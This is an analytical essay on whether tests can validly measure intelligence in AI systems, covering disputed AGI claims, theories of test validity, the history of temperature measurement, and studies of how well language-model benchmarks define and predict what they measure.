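GPT-4's profile gives a reason to doubt that a task indicates the same ability in AI as it does in people. GPT-4 earned all 3 points for writing but none for recognising letters, a task that includes filling in the gap in "do_r". Almost anyone who can write a clear paragraph can do that, but GPT-4 had trouble with individual letters because it processed text in chunks. An examiner who used the letter task to judge literacy, as is reasonable with a child, would have badly underestimated how well GPT-4 wrote.

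Invariance can fail between languages even when only models take the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined whether translated questions differed in difficulty from their English versions by more than the models' overall ability could explain. On average, 48.3% of the questions in a set of mathematics problems did, as did 31.8% in a set of exam questions on many subjects. Across both sets, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. If translation alone can have this effect, examiners can't assume that a test designed for people measures the same thing when machines take it.

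A system that solves a problem has still solved it, but the examiner can infer less from this about how it would do on other problems. A memory test for people can be short because the score indicates how they would do on many tasks that nobody has time to check. Without evidence of invariance, a short test indicates much less about an AI, so the result depends more on exactly which tasks are on the list.

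### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society, a research organisation, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra had nearly completed ARC Prize's games in one harness, but ARC Prize cautioned that a near-perfect score shouldn't count as proof of AGI.

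The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Other tests require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, or a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, 57.2% on a broad academic exam with tools, and 41.4% on a test of automating work. Nobody had tried it on some of the other tests. The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

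People who did have a definition in mind reached different verdicts on the same technology. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to pursue AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Astra's abilities don't settle this disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas is judging the range of tasks and Bach is judging the experience a system needs. That experience is one of the open terms that a list of human abilities was supposed to make unnecessary.

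The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is much more specific, but applying it to Astra still requires interpretation. They regard very long inputs and search tools as workarounds that hide a lack of long-term memory. An examiner might award Astra most of the 10 points for storage if the notes it can keep in Codex count as part of its memory, but none if they count as a workaround. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they recognise that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the harness around it.

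Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a vague target does little harm while we are far from it but more as we get closer. GPT-4, for example, got no points for reasoning, vision, hearing or memory storage, so nobody needed to decide whether notes were a form of memory before concluding that it wasn't AGI. If a system could do everything else on the list, that decision would determine whether it counted as AGI, and so whether a company that had promised to share its profits or stop a project when it reached AGI had to do so.

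The argument works best when the different versions of the target are close together. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London doesn't need to know exactly where London begins, because every plausible boundary is hundreds of miles away. The proposed definitions of AGI are much further apart. A system can be well past the threshold Agüera y Arcas uses and still be far from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, as a stricter definition requires. The vagueness of the term therefore starts to matter long before a system comes close to meeting the stricter definitions.

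Using human abilities as the reference removes some of the indeterminacy. It excludes the perverse environments that caused trouble for the universal measure, and it gives the evaluator people to compare the system with. Most of the indeterminacy remains, because someone still has to choose the items, their weights and the reference population, but these choices are easier to argue about than "a wide range of environments". Brockman and Huang gave their critics nothing that specific to dispute, whereas two examiners who disagree about Astra's notes at least know which 10 points they disagree about.

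## Does an indeterminate definition make a test invalid?

Deciding whether Astra's notes count as memory, or how much weight to give a maze, means completing a definition that someone else left unfinished. A sceptic may doubt that a test can be any good if its makers have to do this. The doubt is nearly as old as intelligence testing. *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an early article, reports that some psychologists defined intelligence as the capacity for "quick and effective adaptation to any situation that may suddenly arise", while others frankly declined to define it.

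### The sceptical argument

In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A test is valid only if its construct, the attribute its makers want to measure, is determinate.
2. Correspondence definitions leave intelligence indeterminate, because they don't settle the criterion of success, the environments, the starting point or the system.
3. A test that takes its construct from such a definition takes over the indeterminacy too.
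4. Therefore, a test that takes its construct from a correspondence definition is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises and applies to the universal measure, the anytime test and ARC-AGI-3. But the premise that validity needs a determinate construct looks doubtful. Philosophers have reached little consensus on how to define measurement itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, yet people can still measure a table. Whether the premise holds depends largely on what "determinate" means, since a word can be indeterminate in several ways.

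### Vague, ambiguous or relative

A vague word has borderline cases. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, though a man with no hair at all is clearly bald. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, as "bat" does and "bald" does not. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats these as distinct kinds of uncertainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that a word can have either without the other. "Bat", for example, is ambiguous but not especially vague.

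A statement is relative when it lacks a parameter. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 km/h while the train travels at 100 km/h. The passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct, so "How fast is the passenger moving?" has no answer until someone names a frame of reference. But "velocity" means the same thing in both cases, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one figure into the other. Similarly, the word "I" always has the same meaning but refers to whoever is speaking.

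Stating the parameter fully resolves relativity but not ambiguity. If a zoologist and a cricketer disagree about how much a bat weighs, they can end the confusion by writing "animal bat" and "cricket bat", but they then have two subjects, and nothing the cricketer finds out is evidence about the animal.

Rudolf Carnap found a more serious case in the word "probability". According to Chen, Carnap concluded that people used it to mean both the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. A historian who thinks it 80% probable that one person wrote the *Iliad* is describing how strongly the evidence supports that claim, since the poem's authorship is a single case with no long-run frequency. A casino that gives a number on the roulette wheel a probability of 1 in 37 is describing how often that number comes up over many spins. Carnap thought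 that no broader concept covered both meanings, so a theory of "probability in general" would have had no subject matter.

Leaving a detail unspecified can also be harmless. Someone who says "I'm going to visit one of my sisters" hasn't said which sister, but the sentence is true whichever one it is. Similarly, the claim that a model can finish a certain game is often true as long as the model finishes it in at least one reasonable harness. But if one harness favours model X and another favours model Y, the comparison "X is better at the game than Y" is neither true nor false until a harness is specified.

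The open terms in correspondence definitions show a mixture of these problems.

| Open term | Kind of indeterminacy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion of success | Mostly ambiguity | Staying alive and getting what one wants are two meanings of "doing well" |
| Environment class and weighting | Relativity, with some vagueness | The rat leads in the dark maze and the pigeon in the lit one; "wide range" has borderline cases |
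| Priors and experience | Relativity and ambiguity | A learner's score depends on where its history begins; "intelligent" can mean skilled or quick to learn |
| System | Relativity, with some vagueness | A model's score depends on its harness; saved notes are a borderline case of memory |

Calling a term's meaning a parameter does not make an ambiguous term relative. If it did, "bat" would have a single meaning, with a parameter that could be set to "animal" or "cricket". Defenders of these definitions therefore cannot remove every ambiguity by saying that intelligence is relative to a criterion, as velocity is relative to a frame of reference.

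The results for different values of the parameter are more closely connected in some cases than in others. If a tester publishes an agent's result in every environment, readers can work out its total under any weights. This is almost as good as the rule for converting velocities between frames of reference. No such rule converts results between harnesses, so the tester has to run the games again, but is still counting the same thing. Leaving offspring and writing good poetry have neither a rule for converting one into the other nor a common thing to count.

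Ambiguity isn't always this easy to tell from a single general meaning. Passing automatic checks and being accepted by users look like two imperfect signs of the same thing, that a software repair works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the two are often hard to tell apart, but doesn't treat this as a reason to give up the distinction between ambiguity and generality.

A test's makers can therefore remove much of the indeterminacy, and they usually have to in order to get a score at all. ARC Prize counts moves in a fixed set of games that draw only on core knowledge, and it names the harness it uses. So the premise that a test inherits the indeterminacy of its definition is false as it stands. The sceptic can answer that the test now measures something its makers specified, and that nobody has shown this to be intelligence. The strength of that answer depends on what makes a test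 valid, which theorists disagree about.

Suppose two AI systems, X and Y, each play 100 unfamiliar games. X wins 80 and Y wins 50, and someone concludes that X is more intelligent than Y. Four accounts of validity lead to quite different views of this conclusion.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

Edwin Boring meant his notorious definition of intelligence, as what the tests test, to be a starting point. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), he called it a narrow definition to use "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Boring already knew that people who retook an intelligence test got much the same score, and that a different test ranked them in approximately the same order. He inferred that the tests shared a common factor. Each test also drew on special abilities, such as arithmetic, which he supposed would cancel out in the total.

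Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work that can be done in a given time. To people who complained that the tests were unfair to slow but accurate workers, he replied that a car with less power has to climb the hill in low gear and gets there after its rivals have moved on. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, which he took to mean only that they had acquired their skill relatively late.

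If intelligence is defined as the score on a test, "X is more intelligent than Y" means that X did better on that test. The construct is then determinate, so the sceptical argument doesn't apply. But the test also can't be wrong about intelligence. If Y beats X at a different set of games, the two results don't conflict, because they concern two different things with the same name. Insa-Cabrera's team rejected their own test because it put people level with a Q-learning program. They couldn't have rejected it for that reason if intelligence had meant the score.

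Boring was more careful than his slogan suggests. He pointed out that a maze for an animal tests a special ability along with the common factor, and he wouldn't count it as an intelligence test until someone had shown that it correlated with the others. By that rule, X's 80 wins would be evidence about intelligence only if success in these games went with success on other tests. This requirement is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on correlations among many tests instead of on one test alone, and the correlations among AI benchmarks change with the group of models that researchers include.

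### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, turned relations of this kind into a theory of validity. They wrote for psychologists who had no agreed standard to check a test against. Anxiety tests lack such a standard, whereas an examiner can check a spelling test by dictating some words.

In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies then find that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55), but have almost no relation to social class or career plans. This pattern fits the theory of anxiety but not the theory of academic ambition, so psychologists can be fairly confident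 that the test measures anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect constructs with each other and with observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. They admitted that this meaning is "underdetermined" when the network is sparse and becomes more definite as research adds laws. They thought such indeterminacy was normal in psychology. "We do not yet know precisely what anxiety is," they wrote, because nobody yet knows all the laws involving it.

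They described how a definition of intelligence might come out of testing. A psychologist begins with a rough idea of intellect and seven short tests. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, while scores on reaction time, sensitivity to touch and dividing lines in half do not. The psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. Later, a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, also correlates closely with the four verbal tests, so the definition has to change again. If this is a legitimate way to work, a valid test doesn't need a determinate construct beforehand.

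Researchers can put limits on how well a test measures something they can't yet define exactly. Suppose that creativity, whatever else it is, is independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit on creativity's share is 36%, so creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation in the scores.

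On this account, "X is more intelligent than Y" is a testable hypothesis. For example, one might expect X to master unfamiliar software from fewer demonstrations than Y, and to recover sooner when the rules of a task change. The hypothesis gains support if such predictions keep holding. Otherwise, either the games are a poor test or the idea of intelligence needs revision.

The account has limits that help the sceptic. Cronbach and Meehl denied that anyone can keep defending a test after repeated negative results, and they held that people who use a construct must accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes hidden resentment, the evidence that convinces one that a test is valid may convince the other that it isn't. The ambiguity of "intelligent" is still a problem for the same reason, since some people use the word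 for skill and others for quick learning.

Psychologists also often cite the theory without applying it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow the recommendation to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers can start with an indeterminate construct, but they then have to make it determinate.

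### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores isn't enough. For example, schoolchildren's height correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but a tape measure does not measure vocabulary.

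On this account, a test's validity depends on whether the word for what it measures refers to something, and people can refer to things they can't define. Doctors talked about malaria, and could often recognise it, long before anyone knew that a parasite caused it. Some thought bad air did, but a fever chart could still have tracked the disease. So a valid test doesn't need a determinate definition.

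A determinate definition isn't sufficient for a valid test either. The sceptical argument doesn't mention this problem for correspondence definitions. A decathlete's total is well defined, but it doesn't cause the athlete to jump far. It is a sum of results, which are caused by things like strength, speed and training. Legg and Hutter's Υ is also a weighted sum of results. Even if someone fixed the reference machine and every other open term, Υ would not cause an agent to succeed in any of the environments.

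A defender of the definition can answer that the formula summarises a capacity inside the agent, and that this capacity causes the test scores. That may be true, but researchers then have to find the capacity, or at least show that there is one rather than many. Positive correlations between benchmarks aren't enough to show this.

On this account, "X is more intelligent than Y" is true if X has more of some attribute, and the 80 wins and 50 wins are evidence for it if differences in that attribute helped to produce them. Researchers can change one part of an AI system and run the test again, which psychologists can rarely do with people. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise its history, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled with the same weights, so differences in what the system could retain evidently caused differences in that score.

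The causal account requires only that the attribute cause some of the variation in scores, so other things can affect them too. Learning ability may well have affected Sol's score in both harnesses. A test can therefore be valid in this sense and still rank X above Y for the wrong reason, such as X's better memory for the early levels.

### A stated interpretation and use

*The Argument-Based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 2013) applies "valid" to interpretations and uses of test scores. An interpretation is valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence. Validation means setting out the chain of inferences from the test performance to the conclusion and checking each one.

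If a company wants to use X rather than Y to operate its new accounting software because X won more games, four things must be true for the choice to be justified.

- The examiners counted the wins correctly.
- X would also win more of the other games they could have chosen.
- A system that learns such games better will learn unfamiliar software better.
- The company will run X in a harness similar to the one in the test.

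If each of the four steps independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. But the step from games to software is probably much weaker than the others, and more games wouldn't strengthen it.

The same 80 wins can support one interpretation and not another. "X wins more games of this kind than Y in this harness" is clear and well supported. "X will learn our software better" is clear but needs more evidence. "X is more intelligent than Y" is unclear, because nobody has said what it covers, and Kane does not count interpretations that are "not well defined" as valid. Of the four accounts, Kane's is the closest to the sceptic's view, but it does not imply that the test itself is invalid.

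### Measuring temperature before defining it

People who think measurement can come before definition usually point to temperature. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, describes in *Inventing Temperature* how scientists had thermometers long before they had a theory of what thermometers measured. Different thermometers also gave different readings.

NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* give figures for three thermometers filled with different liquids. Each is marked at the freezing and boiling points of water, with a hundred equal steps between the marks.

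| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, does, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. To calculate the temperature *T* from an observed volume *V*, the experimenter must know the function *f* in *T* = *f*(*V*), but nobody can establish *f* without independent values of *T*. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

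The notes list four attitudes to the problem. The first is that each kind of thermometer defines its own kind of temperature, which is roughly Boring's attitude to intelligence tests. The second is to pick a standard and stick to it, and the third is to pick the standard that makes the laws of heat simplest. The fourth, which Borsboom and colleagues take towards attributes in general, is that there is a real temperature and at most one of the thermometers measures it correctly.

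Scientists made progress in measuring temperature without first agreeing on an attitude. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other, which required no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred air thermometers.

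Comparisons between different kinds of instrument also helped. According to NYU's notes, Claude Pouillet found in 1837 that mercury freezes at −40.5 °C, using a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this. Chang calls the result a "consistent ring of measurement methods". The modern figure is about −38.8 °C, so the methods agreed on a value that was slightly wrong.

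Chang calls this general pattern epistemic iteration. According to The HPS Podcast, people start an inquiry from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it. People first judged heat by touch and accepted thermometers because they mostly agreed with touch, but before long they trusted thermometers more. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, and the thermometer's single reading explained why both sensations couldn't be right. Later, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules explained why mercury expands.

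Some of this carries over to intelligence, a comparison Cronbach and Meehl drew themselves. The first successful intelligence test, Alfred Binet's, won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for other reasons the child was doing badly at school.

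Bringmann and Eronen (2016) also find parallels between psychological measurement and the history of temperature in *Heating up the measurement debate*. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell, which researchers use to study diseases of the nervous system, go through the same process of correction.

However, the case of the child with three unimpressed teachers is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone can defend a bad test by saying that the judgements that contradict it must be mistaken. When their test contradicted their own judgement, Insa-Cabrera's team trusted their judgement, which was surely right. People came to trust thermometers because their readings revealed regularities in other things. Samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the height of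 the mercury. People could come to trust an AI test in the same way if its scores revealed a pattern in facts that had seemed unrelated.

The analogy is weak in other respects. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different values for how much hotter one bath is than another, but they rank the baths in the same order. (Water gets the order wrong just above freezing, where it shrinks as it warms, which is one reason it isn't used in thermometers.) *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (Sherry, 2011) describes how temperature measurement began with instruments that could only rank things as hotter or colder, and credits Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish these from true thermometers. Sherry thinks this history is a better guide to mental attributes than abstract theories of measurement. But it started from an order that people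 could agree on, and different tests often rank AI systems differently.

Temperature also has an order that doesn't depend on any instrument. When two bricks touch, heat flows from the hotter to the cooler, and if brick A warms brick B and B warms C, then A will warm C. No contest orders intelligence this way. One player may beat another at one game and lose to it at a different one, and even in a single game, the first player can beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

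Thermometers needed fixed points as well. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo examines what people had to stabilise before they could put a number on temperature. Making boiling water a reliable fixed point took a good deal of work. Human performance is the nearest thing to a fixed point for AI, but it varies with who is tested, what they earn and which of their results the examiner uses. The games also become easier if later models train on similar ones.

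When intelligence tests were new, the journalist Walter Lippmann noticed another difference between them and physical measurements. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight in anything from soldiers to molecules of chlorine. A thermometer works the same way in soup and in molten lead, but nobody has shown that a test of reasoning works the same way in people and in language models.

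More research may reduce some of these differences, but one will probably remain. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but that of quality of life cannot. Intelligence seems to lie between them. Better instruments could lead everyone to agree on how many examples a system needs to learn a rule, but they won't resolve disagreement about what is worth learning.

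### Judging a definition by its uses

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose idea, the explicandum, with an exact concept that scientists can use, the explicatum. He thought that, strictly speaking, it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right, because the explicandum is too inexact to determine the answer. One can still ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

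He judged explications by four criteria, which Chen applies to definitions of intelligence.

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres.
- Exactness: the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps scientists to state many general laws.
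- Simplicity: the concept is no more complicated than the other three criteria require.

A new concept can differ from the one it replaces if it is more fruitful. "Fish" once covered nearly everything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, for which Carnap used the Latin word *piscis*, because they could make many more general statements about animals with gills than about animals that swim. The old usage wasn't false, and sailors could continue to use it.

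Expected offspring does well on exactness and has been very fruitful in biology, but as a definition of intelligence it fails on similarity to the ordinary concept, because it rates tardigrades as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula is short, and it is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. Hutter and others have proved theorems with it, but it has so far produced few laws about agents that anyone can build. ARC Prize's efficiency score is exact and fairly simple. Its fruitfulness depends on whether a system's score in the games helps predict what the system does elsewhere.

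Carnap also distinguished classificatory, comparative and quantitative concepts, such as "hot", "hotter than" and "40 °C". A definition of intelligence might satisfy the four criteria as a comparative concept, which would be enough to support claims like "X is more intelligent than Y", without yielding a meaningful number.

The criteria for judging definitions have no set weights, so two judges can rank the same definitions differently if one gives more weight to similarity and the other to exactness. Testers have the same problem when they decide how much weight to give each environment. The judges can still argue from evidence, because they can check whether a concept has produced any laws.

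The vagueness of the everyday word "intelligence" is the reason for explicating it, so it is no objection to the exercise. James likewise called Spencer's formula vague and still found it fertile. The sceptic can fairly demand an exact replacement. If the word is ambiguous, the only real remedy is to replace it with two, as Carnap did with "probability". Researchers could speak of skill and of learning efficiency, and test each separately. They could still use "intelligence" in conversation, as sailors use "fish", but would leave it out of their results.

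### What survives of the argument

The original argument fails. Constructs can start out open, as Cronbach and Meehl showed, and testers can remove relativity by stating their choices. But the sceptic can rebuild it around what people conclude from a score:

1. An interpretation of a score is valid only if someone has stated it clearly and supported it with evidence.
2. Under a correspondence definition, "X is more intelligent than Y" has no clear meaning until someone states the criterion of success, the environments, the starting point and the system.
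3. Evidence that X does better than Y under one set of choices doesn't by itself show that X does better under others.
4. Therefore, a score from one set of choices does not make the unqualified claim that X is more intelligent valid.

This version doesn't undermine the score, or the claim that X does better under the tester's choices. Someone can still support the unqualified claim by showing that X stays ahead under every reasonable set of choices, as one agent can under every weighting of a few games. Failing that, a well-tested network of laws might show that results under one set of choices reliably predict results under the others. Either way, the person making the claim has to provide the evidence. If the makers of a benchmark haven't stated what they want to measure, readers don't even know which qualified claim the score supports. A survey of benchmarks can show how common this omission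 is.

Claude Fable 5.2 outscored GPT-6.2 Astra in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is good evidence that Fable plays such games better when each model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. But Astra got a perfect score with its provider's adapter. Anyone who concludes from the standard harness result that Fable is more intelligent has to explain why a model's own memory shouldn't count, or show that Fable would also be ahead on harder games with its memory switched on.

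## What benchmarks define and what their scores predict

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to find out how often their makers state what they want to measure.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept those that introduced a new test of what language models can do. Twenty-nine specialists then assessed these articles using a codebook, a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. The questions covered the phenomenon the benchmark's makers wanted to measure (the construct), the tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

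Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested, because the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. So roughly 41% of all the articles gave a widely accepted definition, 37% a contested one and 22% none.

A contested definition is less of a problem than a missing one. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, but if a benchmark's makers state which meaning they used, a reader who prefers another can ignore the score. Without a definition, the reader has to guess the meaning from the questions.

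These percentages are approximate. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper, so the newest benchmarks may be better or worse than those it covers.

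### Faults that a definition would not fix

Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every article, but many of these weaknesses had little to do with definitions. One way to identify those that did is to ask whether a clearer definition would have removed them.

| Fault or risk | Share of the 445 benchmarks | Would a clear definition fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the phenomenon | 22% | Yes |
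| Contested definition | 37% | Partly, since people would still disagree |
| Some or all questions chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39% | Not by itself |
| Answers must follow a special format, which can trip up a model that knows the answer | 21% | No |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84% | No |

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, shows that a well-defined benchmark can still produce misleading scores. Its makers described clearly what they were testing, and Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for that purpose. But models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the originals or close copies. Keeping some questions secret would have helped with this, but a better definition would not. The definition matters when someone treats a high score as evidence of logical reasoning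 in general.

Using easily obtained questions can bias a test in unintended ways. Many benchmarks take questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that people can calculate with on paper, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can calculate with long numbers.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random. Drawing at random requires a list of all the possible questions, or a rule for producing them. Such a rule is easy to write for adding two six-digit numbers, but nobody has one for reasoning. If a definition of intelligence doesn't specify the class of environments, even a careful tester doesn't know what to sample from.

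The lack of statistical tests is easier to fix. Suppose one model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 58. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. If they scored the same percentages on 10,000 questions, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

### Different names, similar results

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for signs of these faults in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers wanted to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best and the middling models scored almost the same, and four that gave unreliable results because of how models formatted their answers. Then they compared the model rankings from the other 48.

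If reasoning and knowledge tests measure separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai and colleagues found that they often did not. They also hid a fifth of the individual results for each pair of tests and tried to predict them, first by giving each model a single ability for both tests and then by giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a random correct answer was rated more likely to be correct than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Using separate abilities raised this score by only 0.011 when they paired a reasoning test with a knowledge test, and by slightly more, 0.016, when they paired two reasoning tests.

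The method does detect large differences. Some tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one test of each kind, assuming that the tests measure separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062, and models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

How a test is scored can matter more to model rankings than the concept it tests. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match exactly, and free answers that another language model judged.

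BBQ, a benchmark for bias, illustrates how a test can measure something other than what it was designed to measure. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may be reasoning badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

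Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which makes some models better at nearly everything. A strong general effect can hide smaller differences between abilities. So their results show that these benchmarks separate reasoning from knowledge poorly in current models, but the two may still be different abilities.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

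A score with an unclear meaning could still be useful if it predicted what a model will do next. An average score is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. If a model solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, a prediction based only on that average would assign it an 80% chance on both the easiest problem and the hardest.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by rating questions and models on the same scales. One of the researchers, José Hernández-Orallo, had helped design the anytime test.

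The 18 scales start at 0, and their top level is 5 and above. Eleven measure demands on abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure demands on areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten simple additions is harder to get right than a question with one, but it requires the same arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

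In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on scales like these, following written descriptions and examples of each level. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus that five people reached after rating a sample.

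Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural science.

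Llama answered 62% of the questions behind that estimate correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The method therefore removes the arbitrary weighting that comes from the mix of easy and hard questions, but the tester still has to decide which of the 18 abilities matter.

In *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used the scales to explain why a small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. The makers of both benchmarks describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about 4, and sometimes 5. Either score alone could easily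 mislead someone about how well the model reasons.

They also checked whether each benchmark tested the abilities its makers had named across a wide range of difficulty, and required little of any other ability. None of the 20 met both conditions. For example, one set of civil-service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. However, the range a benchmark must cover is a choice. A driving test with a single level of difficulty would fail this condition but could still identify people who can drive safely.

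### How good are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from a question's 19 ratings, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the words in the question, and with a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text. The table shows the same measure that Desai and colleagues used, averaged over 15 models with more weight on the better ones.

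| What the program had to predict | From demand ratings | From word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

A model's average score would get 0.5 in every row, because it is the same for every question. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model, although they needed four seconds of training per model instead of 300 hours. They did better than the language model on questions from new sources. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities also had a smaller average error, about 4 percentage points compared with 12 for the language model.

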